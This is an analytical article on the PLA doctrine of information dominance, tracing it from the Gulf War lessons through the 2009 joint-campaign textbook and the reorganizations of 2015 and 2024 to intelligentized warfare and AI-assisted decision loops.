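# Information dominance (制信息权) in Chinese military doctrine and its successors in the age of AI

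## What information dominance means and where the idea came from

Information dominance (制信息权, *zhi xinxi quan*) is a concept in the doctrine of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party. A side has information dominance when it can gather, move and use information freely at the time and place that matter, while its enemy cannot. PLA planners organized their thinking about war around this idea from the 1990s through the 2010s, and PLA writers have since extended it to machine intelligence and the human mind.

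"Information" here mostly means ordinary military things: a radar picture, an order sent by radio, a satellite image, the data that steers a missile. In 2009 Yuan Wenxian and a team at the PLA's National Defense University described what happens to an army that loses control of them. Its radios go silent, its radars go blind, its guided weapons stray, and its commanders can no longer coordinate anybody. The soldiers and tanks are all still there, but they have become loose sand. (The team's textbook is available in English as the China Aerospace Studies Institute's *Lectures on Joint Campaign Information Operations*; the institute belongs to the US Air Force's university.)

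### The PLA's definitions

*PLA Perspectives on Network Warfare in "Informationized Local Wars"* (Cheng, 2022), testimony to a commission that advises the US Congress, reports definitions of information dominance from two official Chinese reference works. The PLA's 2011 volume of military terminology defines it as control of information and its flow at a particular time and within a particular space. According to the 2007 edition of the Chinese military encyclopedia, that control involves collecting more information than the enemy, managing it faster and using it more precisely.

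The words about time and space matter because information dominance may be temporary. *People's Liberation Army Operational Concepts*, a study by Burke, Gunness and colleagues for the research organization RAND, finds that PLA researchers would like to hold the advantage throughout a campaign but mostly expect to hold it in episodes, during the critical phases. Yuan's team also calls information dominance relative and unstable. On that reading, a commander could be outmatched for most of a war and still have information dominance for the few hours when a landing force crosses a strait.

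The Chinese term follows an older pattern. 制 (*zhi*) means to control or hold in check, 权 (*quan*) means power or authority, and the word between them names what one side commands, as in 制空权 for the air and 制海权 for the sea. Cheng lists newer terms of this kind for space (制天权), networks (制网络权) and electronics (制电子权), all of which contribute to information dominance. Translating the characters one by one gives "control of information power", a phrase used throughout the English version of Yuan's book. "Command of information", on the model of "command of the air", would be closer.

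Information superiority (信息优势) is weaker than information dominance. It means only that one side has a better picture of the battlefield than the other, so an army can have it while the enemy's radars still work. Dominance adds denial, meaning that one side uses information freely and prevents the other from doing so. PLA writers repeatedly blur this distinction. Yuan's team use the two terms almost interchangeably, sometimes within one sentence, and the encyclopedia's wording, "more, faster, more precisely", is itself a comparison. The distinction explains the concept's purpose, but it is a poor guide to what a particular PLA author meant in a given passage.

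Burke and colleagues describe "three superiorities" at the core of PLA campaign planning, in information, in the air and at sea, with information ranked first. The reasoning is that aircraft need to find targets and avoid radar, ships need to navigate, and both need orders, so a force that cannot use information cannot win control of the air or the sea. Cheng (2019), in *Getting to Where the PLA Needs to Be*, finds PLA authors arguing that no other kind of dominance is possible without information dominance. Yuan's team are more careful, warning their students that information operations (reconnaissance, attack and defense aimed at information systems) are not all-powerful and work only in combination with firepower and maneuver.

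### From the Gulf War to "informatized local wars"

China has not fought a war since 1979, and the idea of information dominance grew out of other countries' wars. In early 1991, China's generals were awed by how quickly an American-led coalition defeated Iraq. Fravel (2018), in *Shifts in Warfare and Party Unity*, a history of changes in Chinese strategy, dates the response to the first days of March 1991, when the Central Military Commission (CMC), the Party body that commands the PLA, began an army-wide study of the war. Its members concluded that high technology had changed how wars are fought, that China's next war would probably resemble this one, and that China was nowhere near ready. Jiang Zemin, the CMC's chairman, said that June, "We really do lag far behind in weapons and equipment."

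Yuan's team later described the Gulf War in terms of information. In their account, the coalition began jamming Iraq's command systems a week before the war, widened the jamming to all communications 24 hours before the attack, and covered every frequency band five hours before the main assault. F-117 stealth aircraft destroyed the telecommunications building in Baghdad. Yuan's team also says that the time American forces needed to find a target, hit it and assess the result fell from 100 minutes in the Gulf War to 40 in Kosovo, 20 in Afghanistan and 10 in Iraq in 2003. They cite no source for these figures, which may well be rough, but the trend impressed Chinese officers because the side that moves information faster can shoot first.

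This account involves some hindsight, because the lesson in the early 1990s was about high technology in general. Cheng's 2019 testimony lists what PLA analysts then expected of future wars: better weapons, deeper battlefields, fighting around the clock, more joint operations between the services, and a paramount role for command, control, communications and intelligence. Information was one of their concerns from the beginning, but it took roughly a decade to become the main one.

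That takeover is visible in the military strategic guidelines (军事战略方针), the Party leadership's highest guidance on what kind of war the PLA must prepare for. Since the late 1980s that has always been a local war, meaning one limited in area and aims, but the guidelines' description of it has changed.

| CMC adoption | War the PLA must be able to win | Operating principle | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
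| January 1993 | Local wars under modern, especially high-technology, conditions | Integrated operations, key-point strikes | Jiang's speech appeared in 2006 |
| June 2004 | Local wars under informatized conditions | Integrated operations, precision strikes to subdue the enemy | Defense white paper, December 2004 |
| Probably summer 2014 | Informatized local wars | Information in the lead, precision strikes on vital points, joint operations for victory | Defense white paper, May 2015 |

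("Informatized", 信息化, means transformed by information technology.) The 1993 change came nearly two years after the study of the Gulf War began. Fravel attributes the delay to a split in the Party leadership after the Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989, saying the generals could not get a new strategy adopted until the split healed in 1992.

Sources disagree about the middle date because they refer to different events. *China's Emerging National Defense Strategy* (You, 2004) puts the change in 2002, Fravel puts it in June 2004, and Burke and colleagues say Jiang was already updating the wording in 1999. Articles about informatized conditions began appearing in PLA journals in 1999. Jiang brought the phrase into official use in a speech in December 2002, as an improvement to the existing guidelines. The CMC then adopted an adjusted guideline at an enlarged meeting in June 2004, and the government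 made it public in a white paper six months later. You was writing a month before the white paper came out, so 2002 was the natural date to give.

You also traces the new word to the American campaigns that followed the attacks of September 2001, which convinced PLA planners that connecting their weapons mattered more than buying better ones. The PLA had no unified system for command, communications and surveillance, and its services coordinated badly. Fravel writes that the wars in Kosovo and Iraq pushed planners in the same direction, but classes the 2004 guideline as a minor change to the 1993 strategy.

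The next revision was smaller still on paper. Fravel's 2015 China Brief article, *China's New Military Strategy*, points out that the CMC merely deleted four characters, the ones meaning "under the conditions of". A researcher at the PLA's Academy of Military Science called the deletion a qualitative change all the same: information had been a condition of war and was now its leading element. Here the English reader can easily go wrong. Fravel's article renders the opening of the 2015 operating principle, 信息主导, as "information dominance". Those characters mean that information leads or guides operations. They are not 制信息权, and the white paper's phrase is no evidence that the PLA had written that term into its top-level strategy. (The CMC adopted another set of guidelines, "for the new era", in 2019; it was broadly consistent with its predecessors.)

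In January 1999 the PLA issued its guidelines for joint campaigns. According to Yuan's team, this was the first time that information operations appeared in its operational regulations. These guidelines are a *gangyao* (纲要), a binding outline of how to fight, and rank well below the strategic guidelines, despite the shared English name. The CMC issued seven such campaign outlines that month, along with a new generation of operations regulations. CNA, an American research organization that held a conference on these rules in 2002, expected them to change how the PLA trained its troops, taught its officers and organized its forces. Joint commanders now had to plan for seizing and keeping information dominance.

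### What counts as information

PLA writers define the information domain very broadly. In the 2011 terminology volume, its electromagnetic part runs from super-low radio frequencies through visible light to ultraviolet. Its network part covers far more than the internet. Cheng notes that 网络战, which English writers usually translate as "cyber war", actually means "network warfare", and that these networks include those for command, intelligence and air defense. The domain also includes cables, server farms and command posts, since bombing a server farm can stop the flow of information as surely as a virus can. PLA authors have not settled how to divide the domain. Some treat network space as a sixth domain of war alongside land, sea, air, space and the electromagnetic spectrum, while others include the spectrum in network space and count five.

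The information domain also includes people. Yuan's team list psychological warfare among the main means of information operations, alongside electronic and network warfare, and Cheng reports that PLA thinkers consider political warfare integral to information dominance. In this view, information can itself be a threat if it weakens the will of leaders, soldiers or the public. The PLA's first mission is to protect the Party's hold on power, so, unlike most armed forces, it has a military interest in what its own citizens read and believe.

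American joint doctrine has a similar term, the "information environment", which covers the people, organizations and systems that collect, process, spread or act on information. This overlaps almost completely with the PLA's domain, but the PLA definition is about seizing and keeping control, as one would with airspace. American doctrine treats the environment as the setting for every operation, and the 2006 American definition of information operations that Yuan's team quote is about influencing or disrupting the enemy's decisions while protecting one's own. The two countries organized their forces accordingly. When Cheng testified in 2022, the United States divided space, cyber and electronic warfare among several commands and services, whereas China had put them together in one Strategic Support Force.

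The contrast can be exaggerated, because the PLA took much of its vocabulary from the Americans. *Toward an Understanding of People's Liberation Army Information Warfare Doctrine* (Tavenner 2000), a master's thesis by a US Air Force captain, quotes the China analyst James Mulvenon's remark that many PLA definitions "sound eerily familiar". Yuan's team acknowledge this as insiders, listing the copying of foreign theory among the PLA's weaknesses. They claim "informatized operations" as a Chinese term, but add that it is close to the American "network-centric warfare".

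Tavenner thought the PLA's borrowing of American ideas about information warfare would fail. He argued that these ideas had grown out of decades of long-range bombing, and that the PLA had copied the definitions without the experience behind them. In particular, he said, it lacked a shared method for choosing targets. He also thought the Party's habit of controlling information would hinder the speed and flexibility that the American concepts assume.

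The first half of that prediction has not held up. By 2009 Yuan's team were devoting a whole chapter to target selection, and Burke and colleagues list "target-centric warfare" as a key PLA concept for the period after 2015. The second half is harder to dismiss. A doctrine that relies on units sharing everything quickly fits poorly with a political system that restricts who may know what, and textbooks can't show how the two would work together in a war.

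The PLA's main addition was to approach the idea from the weaker side. American planners of the same years could start from an information advantage, while Chinese planners had to take it from an opponent. Yuan's team say openly that they are writing for an army that expects a better-informed enemy. They therefore stress that the weaker side can attack information systems too, and should do so early.

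### How much weight each kind of text carries

Nearly everything outsiders know about information dominance comes from documents, which differ greatly in authority. Burke and colleagues rank the Party's military theory highest, followed by the strategic guidelines and then operational doctrine. The guidelines bind the whole PLA, but they are short and general. The CMC introduces them in speeches that it may not publish for years, if ever.

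The operational regulations and outlines come next. Analysts would most like to read these, but the PLA does not release them. After 2004 it drafted new regulations and twelve new joint campaign outlines to match the informatized guideline, but it never issued them. A trial outline for joint operations followed only in November 2020. The 1999 rulebook therefore seems to have remained the formal one for most of the period in which the PLA said it was preparing for informatized war. This is a reason for some caution about how far the PLA had adopted the theory.

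Official reference works, such as the 2011 terminology volume, reliably define terms but don't address whether anyone can do what the terms describe. Teaching texts go into far more detail. Yuan's book is valuable because it is based on the unpublished joint campaign outline and was written with help from the General Staff. But it was trial course material, and it asks readers for corrections and admits that PLA scholars disagree about the concept in its title. It also repeats war stories without sources, including a claim that Yugoslav hackers shut down the computer network of the American aircraft carrier *Roosevelt* for three hours.

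The Academy of Military Science and the National Defense University each publish their own version of *The Science of Military Strategy*. The book carries more weight than a course text because the academy helps write doctrine, but it is an institution's considered opinion and is not binding. Essays in the PLA's newspaper, the *Liberation Army Daily*, rank lowest because most of them are one officer's argument. They are useful for finding out when a term came into use. Fravel inferred the timing of the last change in the table partly by counting a phrase in the newspaper. It had appeared fifty times in all, thirty-eight of them since mid-August 2014.

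Translation adds further doubt, and some American translations of PLA texts were produced by software. The translation of the *Lectures* doesn't mention using software, but it is also inconsistent. The same 1999 document is an "Outline" in the preface and "Guidelines" in the first chapter. American spending on information operations in 1985 appears as "$56 hundred millions" instead of $5.6 billion, because Chinese counts large sums in units of a hundred million. Readers can correct that figure, but it is much harder to tell from the English alone whether "information superiority" in a given passage translates 信息优势 or 制信息权.

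## How the PLA plans to win information dominance

The PLA's plan for winning information dominance rests on the claim that information holds an army together. In their 2009 textbook, Yuan Wenxian's team call information the "binder" and "multiplier" of a modern force. Sensors, commanders, missiles, ships and supply units can fight together only while information passes between them. An attacker who can stop that flow doesn't have to destroy the enemy's forces one by one, which suits the PLA because it expects those forces to be individually better than its own.

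PLA writers call this kind of war system-of-systems confrontation (体系对抗), because the fight is between two whole networks rather than between separate units. Yuan's team divide each network into five parts. The three main targets are the sensors that build a picture of the battlefield, the systems that carry information, and command and control. Once these stop working, the other two parts, the striking forces and their support, should become much less useful. Yuan's team call this paralysis, and they expect the side that inflicts it to win control of the air and sea more easily, and with it the initiative in the campaign.

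The figures cited for this claim are American strike times, which fell from 100 minutes in the Gulf War to 10 minutes in Iraq in 2003. Even if the figures are right, they show only that an army with better information gets faster, not that an army without it falls apart. The evidence for that is mostly Iraq's collapse in 1991, when jamming, stealth aircraft and cruise missiles were all used together, so it is hard to say how much the loss of information contributed by itself.

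### Reconnaissance, attack and defense

Yuan's team sum up the plan in a slogan: active offense, "sabotaging networks and severing the chain" (破网断链), thorough protection, and local information dominance. The networks are the enemy's surveillance and early warning systems, its command communications, and the civilian systems its forces depend on. The chains carry intelligence to commanders, orders to units, and guidance to weapons.

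Reconnaissance comes first and starts in peacetime. Electronic reconnaissance finds the enemy's radars and radios and records how they behave. Network reconnaissance finds out what software the enemy uses, how its networks fit together and where they are weak. The team say that attackers need this information before they can prepare anything suited to a particular network. Much of the work of winning information dominance therefore happens before a war, and a country that finds an intruder in its networks may be unable to tell spying from preparation for an attack.

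Electronic warfare mainly disrupts the collection and transmission of information, while network warfare mainly disrupts its processing and use. In an air defense system, for example, a radar detects an aircraft, a radio link carries the report, a computer combines it with others, and a missile battery receives a target. Jamming can blind the radar or block the link, and a network attack can corrupt the computer's processing of the reports that still get through. Yuan's team call the combination 网电一体战, or integrated network-electronic warfare, and expect it to do far more damage than either method alone, because a defender who counters one still faces the other.

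Both methods are "soft", however, and their effects wear off. The team admit that soft attacks can hardly ever remove an enemy's defenses completely, so they add missiles, aircraft, artillery and special forces to destroy command centers, communication hubs and radar stations. They call firepower the most thorough way to destroy an information system. Bombing is therefore more central to information operations than the name suggests. The list of weapons also includes missiles that home in on a radar's own signal, electromagnetic pulse weapons, and directed-energy weapons such as lasers. (One chapter of the English version calls this last group "direction finding" weapons, almost certainly a translator's slip.)

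Psychological warfare targets the people who use the information. It is meant to confuse commanders and wear down the will of soldiers and civilians, and the team want to time it with missile strikes to increase the shock. They suggest tools ranging from leaflets and broadcasts to holograms and "thinking control weapons", but don't explain what these weapons are or whether anyone has built one.

Defense means keeping the PLA's own information moving. Units hide and disperse their equipment, set up decoys, keep backups, and separate important military networks from public ones. Yuan's team still give priority to attack, because even a perfect defense leaves the enemy's systems untouched. They contrast Yugoslavia in 1999, which resisted actively and shot down an F-117 stealth aircraft, with Iraq in 1991, which mostly hid and achieved nothing. This is thin evidence, because Yugoslavia also lost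 its war, and shooting down an aircraft is ordinary air defense that counts as information attack only under a very broad definition.

Jammers packed into a small area also interfere with friendly radios and radars, and a unit that jams at the wrong moment can spoil another unit's attack. The team proposes a single joint plan that assigns targets, areas, times and frequencies to every unit. This requires close cooperation between the services, which the PLA has historically been bad at.

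### Blockading an island

Yuan's team apply these methods to several kinds of campaign, including a blockade of an enemy-held island. They don't name the island in that chapter, but it is almost certainly Taiwan, since the book ends with a survey of American and Taiwanese information operations.

The blockade is meant to cut the island's economic and military ties with the outside and wear it down until it submits. The team add an "information blockade" to the usual mines, ships and aircraft, which cuts the island's communications with the world and between its own units. They rank it above every other means of blockade because they expect it to paralyze military command and throw the economy and society into chaos.

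In the first phase, the PLA tries to get into position unnoticed. Its units restrict their radio signals, stage electronic feints and spread misleading reports, while jammers cover the submarines and aircraft that are laying mines. Commanders may expel hostile countries' journalists. The PLA then fights for control of the area. It uses jamming, network attacks and firepower against early-warning radars, air defense communications and weapons control systems to support the forces fighting for control of the air and sea. Aircraft do much of the jamming because land-based transmitters can't easily move to where they are needed and ship-based ones have a limited range.

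The third phase, the sustained blockade, could last a long time. Reconnaissance units look for ships and aircraft trying to get through, then report their positions to the forces that will stop them. Attack units keep hitting the island's information systems, including any newly discovered ones, and propaganda encourages war-weariness. When the blockade ends, the PLA jams the enemy's radars to cover its withdrawal and, if necessary, makes it look as though the blockading force is still there.

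The team acknowledge that the operation would take place in busy international waters and airspace, where a mistake could harm other countries' interests and widen the war. They also doubt that the PLA can achieve all-around information superiority, so they settle for a local information blockade in the most important areas. This compromise is awkward because a landing force might need only a few hours of information dominance to get ashore, but a blockade has to keep working for weeks or months, and the island's defenders can use every gap to repair a link or bring in a ship.

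### Measuring success

Yuan's team devote a chapter to how a commander can tell whether these efforts are working. They prefer numbers to general impressions. Their methods include mathematical scoring, computer simulation (which they say is the most common) and live exercises (the most realistic, but also the most expensive). The scores draw on four groups of capabilities.

| Capability | Examples of what evaluators would measure |
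|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Range and sensitivity of sensors; number of targets watched at once; chance of breaking a code |
| Attack | Jamming power and range; chance of entering a network and of leaving undetected; degree of damage |
| Defense | Resistance to jamming; average repair time; speed at which equipment can move |
| Support | Amount of data carried; transmission delay; rate of errors in the data |

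Most of these measures describe the PLA's own equipment, and far fewer describe the enemy. A jammer's power rating, for example, doesn't show whether an enemy commander has stopped receiving reports. The team recognize this problem. They call the effect of a soft attack "a fuzzy notion" and suggest fuzzy mathematics, which can turn a vague judgment such as "badly disrupted" into a score. Another of their methods combines many measures into one result, but they warn that the result depends on the decision-maker's preferences.

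A satellite can photograph a bombed radar station, but a radar that has gone quiet may be broken, or its crew may have switched it off to hide it. An air commander who wrongly assumes it is broken could send aircraft into working air defenses.

### When networks bend instead of breaking

Yuan's textbook claims less than its talk of paralysis suggests. It warns that information operations are not all-powerful. It also says that the enemy is strong and the PLA weak in this field, and expects that to last for a long time. In 2009 it described the PLA's specialized network and psychological warfare units as just getting started. It judged that the PLA could not control information across a whole campaign for the foreseeable future, so it set the goal of local dominance in the main direction of attack and at critical moments.

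Even local paralysis assumes that a network fails more or less all at once. The defensive advice from Yuan's team gives reason to doubt this. It recommends overlapping communication networks, spare systems, and dispersed, mobile equipment. If these measures can keep the PLA's networks running, they can do the same for an enemy's. A well-prepared enemy would then lose speed and accuracy gradually, while its units kept operating on older information and existing orders.

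Gradual damage would still help the PLA. If jamming and network attacks slowed the Americans from the team's figure of 10 minutes per strike back to 40, many moving targets would escape, and Chinese ships and missile launchers would survive longer. But the team also give 40 minutes as the figure for Kosovo, where NATO won. By the textbook's numbers, an enemy could lose three-quarters of its speed and still be far from loose sand. The PLA would then have to win the rest of the battle by ordinary means.

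The other difficulty is that the PLA is acquiring the same weakness. Yuan's team write that a break in any one link can affect a whole information system. They expect the enemy to attack the PLA's computer networks and electronic warfare equipment first, and say that losing these could leave unharmed troops and weapons unable to work together. Their chapter on island landings describes a force that was only partly networked in 2009, with services that could not fully communicate or share information. The PLA has been trying to fix this ever since. In the joint operations Cheng described in 2022, a single network would connect all the services and draw on local and national civilian sources. Each improvement makes the PLA more effective while the network works, but also gives an enemy more to gain by attacking it.

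Protecting the network also has drawbacks. A force that keeps its radios silent and radars off is harder to find and jam, but it sees and communicates less. The right balance depends on what the enemy is doing at that moment, so it can't be set in advance in a textbook.

If both sides are vulnerable and attack works better than defense, each has a reason to strike first, and the team recommend attacking before the enemy does. They also hope that a strong capability for information attack will deter the enemy from starting a conflict. They compare this to nuclear weapons, arguing that China's own bomb could end nuclear blackmail but shelters and protective equipment could not. The comparison is strained because a government can display a missile without making it less dangerous, but if it reveals its way into an enemy's network, it will probably lose that access.

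### From one force to three

When Yuan's team wrote, the PLA's information units were spread across the army, navy, air force and missile force. The reorganization of December 31, 2015 brought many of them together in the Strategic Support Force. According to *New Frontiers in China's Military Organisation* (2025), a study by India's Takshashila Institution, the new force absorbed several branches of the old General Staff Department, including the one responsible for espionage and technical reconnaissance in cyberspace.

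Cheng called it "very much the PLA's Information Warfare Force", responsible for winning the space, network and electronic dominance that information dominance depends on. Space dominance concerns satellites, and by 2022 the PLA had tested weapons that could destroy or disrupt them. Network dominance means that one's own networks run smoothly and the enemy's do not, and electronic dominance is the equivalent for radar, radio and other uses of the electromagnetic spectrum. The force also took over Base 311, the PLA's best-known psychological warfare unit, so it now had nearly all the means in the 2009 textbook except conventional firepower.

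The same reform replaced seven military regions with five theater commands, each with a permanent joint headquarters. Until then, a ground forces officer had always led each region, and joint staffs had not regularly worked together in peacetime. The US Army's T2COM, in *China Accelerates Modernization by Applying Lessons From Russia-Ukraine War* (2025), describes the reforms as an attempt to fix the PLA branches' historical inability to work together. Cheng thought every theater headquarters probably had a contingent from the Strategic Support Force.

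In April 2024 Xi Jinping, who leads the Party and chairs the CMC, dissolved the Strategic Support Force after a little over eight years and replaced it with an Aerospace Force, a Cyberspace Force and an Information Support Force. The Jamestown Foundation's *Cyberspace Force Equipment at the 2025 Military Parade* treats the Cyberspace Force as a key unit in the PLA's plans for future war. The Information Support Force is responsible for keeping information flowing within the PLA. Diálogo Américas' *China's Restructured Armed Services Include Force That Seeks Information Dominance* (2025), an article from a US military magazine, reports that Xi gave it a key role in building and using the PLA's information systems.

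The breakup alone doesn't prove the Takshashila Institution's conclusion that putting so many complex fields under one command was a "failed experiment", though that conclusion may be right. The old force may have combined tasks that had little in common, its leaders may have disappointed Xi, or the PLA may have decided that its internal networks needed their own force. The last explanation would at least fit the 2009 textbook, in which information attack and information defense belong to separate bodies that must work together. The new structure makes that separation clearer, but a joint commander must now coordinate across more boundaries.

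### Joint command and readiness

Whether the PLA could carry out the plan depends largely on how well its commanders can work together under pressure. Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026) expect them to have trouble in *Peace Disease*, a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). PLA units have both a military commander and a political commissar. The Party values this arrangement for strengthening political control, but in combat it could cause disagreements, discourage initiative and slow decisions, so an opening created by jamming might close before the two leaders agree on how to use it.

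Jones and colleagues also expect the PLA to have difficulty with joint operations, despite its standing joint commands, and with "dynamic targeting", which means quickly finding, attacking and assessing targets that were not in the original plan. War on the Rocks relays a similar assessment, that China would struggle to coordinate strikes and damage assessment among its services quickly enough. These difficulties would affect a central part of the 2009 plan. The PLA can prepare a long list of fixed radar stations and command centers before the war, but the sustained phase of a blockade depends on finding systems that have moved, stayed hidden or come back into service.

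Corruption could hide such problems from the PLA's own leaders. The CSIS study lists falsified training certificates and evaluation reports among corruption's likely effects. Yuan's team wanted to judge information operations by simulation and live exercises, but neither is a reliable test if officers make up the results.

The Pentagon published its latest annual report on the PLA, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), in late December 2025. According to War on the Rocks (2026), it gives the clearest account so far of Xi's goal of being able to win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027, even if the United States takes part. Erickson (2025), in *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report*, highlights its findings, some not previously public, on the widespread removal of generals and admirals, and its conclusion that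 China has kept making steady progress despite the removals. Much of the report's information stops in late 2024 or early 2025, when the three new forces were less than a year old, so it is a poor guide to how well they work now.

It also came out just before the most serious removals. *The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars* (2026) recounts that Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the CMC, and Liu Zhenli, the head of its Joint Staff Department, lost their posts in January 2026. Liu's department succeeded the body that planned the PLA's wars. Jones and colleagues think the purges would probably reduce combat effectiveness, and doubt that political loyalty is a good basis for choosing replacements.

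These findings need some discounting, because Jones and colleagues set out to examine the PLA's weaknesses to balance studies that dwell on its strengths. They interviewed military operators from the United States and several Asian and Pacific countries who had dealt with the PLA directly, but nobody, including these operators, has seen it fight a modern war. Jones and colleagues also find that China has improved in almost every area. The US Army is more impressed by this trend. T2COM's *China Expanding Joint Forces Training Centers and OPFOR* (2026) says the PLA is rapidly improving its command and control through realistic training against dedicated opposing forces. Both judgments can be true, because an army can improve quickly and still be unready for the hardest operation it plans, and little time remains before 2027.

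The CSIS study recommends that in a war the United States aggressively attack the PLA's networks with space, cyber and electronic warfare and long-range weapons, to create uncertainty among PLA commanders and set them against their commissars. Yuan's team would find this approach familiar.

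## From information to machine intelligence: intelligentized warfare and 制智权

For much of the informatized period, PLA writers assumed that more information meant better information. According to Cheng, they argued that data from many kinds of sensor would give a more accurate picture, partly because an enemy would have to fool all the sensors consistently. They also recognized that commanders might receive more data than they could handle, and a Chinese book from 2011 expected sensors and weapons to become smart enough to sort the data before it reached them. But this was a technical detail in a theory about collecting information, moving it and denying it to the enemy.

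Sheng Fei, Liang Haimin and Song Zhifeng wrote in November 2026 in China Military Online's *把握作战体系智能化演进特征*, an essay on how combat systems become intelligent, that informatization gave armies real-time data and connected their forces. But people still process much of that data by hand, and this has become a bottleneck. An officer who receives ten times as many radar tracks has no more time to examine them. If both sides have more data than they can use, the side that understands it and decides first has the advantage.

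PLA authors usually explain this with the OODA loop, an idea from the US Air Force fighter pilot John Boyd. He described combat as a cycle in which each side observes, orients itself (works out what it is seeing), decides and acts, then observes again because the situation has changed. *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 1* (Murray, Annett and Giordano, 2026) summarizes the aim as doing all this more skillfully and rapidly than the opponent. *Finding the Right Model* (Friedman, 2023) considers the PLA's use of the loop a key to how it organizes information warfare.

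A writer in the *Liberation Army Daily* (PLA Daily, 2021) put the length of the loop at about three days in the Gulf War, three hours in Kosovo, 19 minutes in Afghanistan and 10 minutes in Iraq in 2003. In the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, drones found and struck targets almost at once. The writer concluded that a commander relying on experience alone is now too slow. The times for the Gulf War and Kosovo are far longer than those in Yuan Wenxian's 2009 textbook, while those for Afghanistan and Iraq nearly match. The two sets of figures may measure different things, and they are better evidence of what PLA writers believe than of the actual speed of operations.

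Information dominance mostly concerns the first step of the loop and the links between steps. Intelligentized warfare (智能化战争) is the PLA's name for the form of war it expects artificial intelligence (AI) and autonomous systems to bring. The concept shifts attention to the middle of the loop, where people or machines have to understand the situation and decide what to do. Intelligence superiority (制智权, *zhi zhi quan*) is an advantage in understanding and deciding.

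### How a third step became a stage of its own

At first, 智能化 ("intelligentization", or "smartification") was only the last part of informatization. In 2015 Major General Wang Kebin, who had run the General Staff's informatization department, divided China's "information revolution" into digitalization, networkization and intelligentization. Roughly, an army first turns its information into data, then connects the computers that hold it, then uses them to interpret it. Elsa Kania used the three terms as the title of her 2017 article in The Strategy Bridge, *数字化 – 网络化 – 智能化*.

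Two outside events made the third step look more important. One was the Pentagon's "Third Offset", an attempt to regain a technological lead through AI and autonomy, which PLA analysts studied closely. The other was the program AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in the spring of 2016. Kania describes PLA strategists treating the match as proof that a machine could do the kind of complex analysis that war requires. It was weaker proof than they thought, because Go players see the whole board and can't change the rules, whereas most of the PLA's 2009 textbook is about hiding one's own forces and disabling the enemy's means of observation.

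The government gave the idea official standing in its July 2019 defense white paper, which said that war was becoming informatized and that intelligentized war was beginning to appear. The previous strategy paper, in 2015, had dealt only with informatized war. In August 2020, the PLA's National Defense University released a revised *Science of Military Strategy*, its core textbook for senior officers. Joel Wuthnow compared it with the 2017 edition in China Brief's *What I Learned From the PLA's Latest Strategy Textbook*. He quotes a postscript in which the editors explain that the form of war is shifting from informatization to intelligentization. Five years earlier, intelligentization had been treated as the third step of informatization rather than as a separate stage.

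### What 制智权 means

The term 制智权 follows the pattern of 制信息权. Here 智 means the power to understand and decide, not spying. "Command of intelligence" would be a closer translation than "intelligence superiority", especially since PLA authors have another term, 智能优势, for simply being ahead. Ren Zehua and Jing Bing of the PLA's infantry college used that milder term in 2018 for an advantage that comes from combining human and machine intelligence.

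Pang Hongliang is among the PLA authors who use 制智权. He was also early to the wider idea, announcing the dawn of an "intelligentized military revolution" in the *PLA Daily* in January 2016, before AlphaGo's match with Lee. Authors who write about controlling or seizing intelligence don't all mean the same thing. *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, Iida's survey for Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, covers several of these authors. Dong Jianmin, who wrote in 2019 that future wars would be fought to seize dominance of intelligence, was concerned with command. In his view, human brains and senses can't absorb a battle that changes every moment, so a commander without a machine adviser will decide too late.

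Li Wei and Zhao Zipeng (2020), in *打造未来作战优势链路*, an essay on building a chain of advantages for future operations, present 制智权 more as an engineering program. They call it the "key support" for winning and say it is built from better data, computing power, algorithms and weapons control. They also say the first contest is over control of data, which makes something very like information dominance a foundation of intelligence superiority. Liu Haimin and Guo Qiucheng, whom Iida also cites, instead expect the priorities in the struggle for control to shift from information, sea and air to intelligence, space and networks. Li and Zhao's version is easier to believe, because a machine cut off from its sensors has no new data to work with.

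Takagi's *New Tech, New Concepts* found no official definition of intelligentized warfare, whereas information dominance had one. The definitions cited here agree on little except that AI is central. Li Shijiang and colleagues at the National Defense University defined intelligentized warfare as war supported mainly by AI technologies and methods. Li Minghai, at the same university, added networked devices and seven domains, including human cognition. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *A Smarter Battlefield*, China's state news agency defined the related term "intelligent operations" partly through slogans, such as "full use of AppCloud" and "brain-machine fusion".

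### Machines in the OODA loop

Li and Zhao describe the loop in the most detail. Suppose the PLA is looking for a warship. To *observe*, its systems combine satellite images, drone video, underwater sensor data and intercepted signals, aligned by time and location. To *orient*, software connects a radar signal with a blurred shape in a photograph, compares both with its records, and forecasts where the ship is going. To *decide*, algorithms trained on many simulated battles propose plans, which Li and Zhao hope will draw on connections that no human would have worked out. To *act*, the system loads routes and strike plans into the weapons, before launch or in flight, and image recognition corrects their aim as they close on a moving target. The system then assesses the damage, and the loop starts again.

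Li and Zhao want to trap the enemy warship's crew in the observing and orienting stages of its own decision loop. By the time the crew has worked out what is attacking, the attack has changed and they have to look again. An essay on the Chinese news site Huanqiu adds that AI should let a commander handle more decisions in parallel, as well as make each one faster.

This differs from the paralysis that PLA planners hoped to cause by breaking an enemy's network. The ship's radars and radios can all be working while its crew's conclusions are out of date. That avoids one weakness of the 2009 plan, because an enemy can fall behind even if its networks are only degraded. But it helps most when minutes matter, as they do in missile defense. In a blockade that lasts for months, the slowest decisions will be political ones, which don't depend on computing power.

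An adversary can also mislead a loop, and a faster loop then reaches the wrong action sooner. A writer in PLA Daily (2020) warned that algorithms built on big data remain fragile when fed "toxic" data. Sheng and colleagues add that doctored inputs can deceive a machine's perception, and that automated decisions can spread one node's failure through the whole system. Using many sensors offers limited protection here, despite the older argument that they are hard to fool, because one corrupted model may misread all of them.

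In *淺談中共「兵棋推演變革」*, an article for Taiwan's navy journal about changes in PLA wargaming, Chang recommends polluting the PLA's data and staging tactical deceptions to make its AI systems fail.

### Who decides

PLA writing from 2026 shows how far the concern has shifted from obtaining information to filtering it. Zhang and Meng (2026) discuss how intelligentized war changes thinking in *理解把握智能化战争认知方式变革*, published in the *PLA Daily* on November 24. They argue that commanders used to piece together a puzzle with missing parts but now have too many parts. Algorithms should therefore assess how reliable and timely each report is, remove the "noise" and rank what remains. Machines, they write, should handle quantities, while people make the qualitative judgments about strategy and values.

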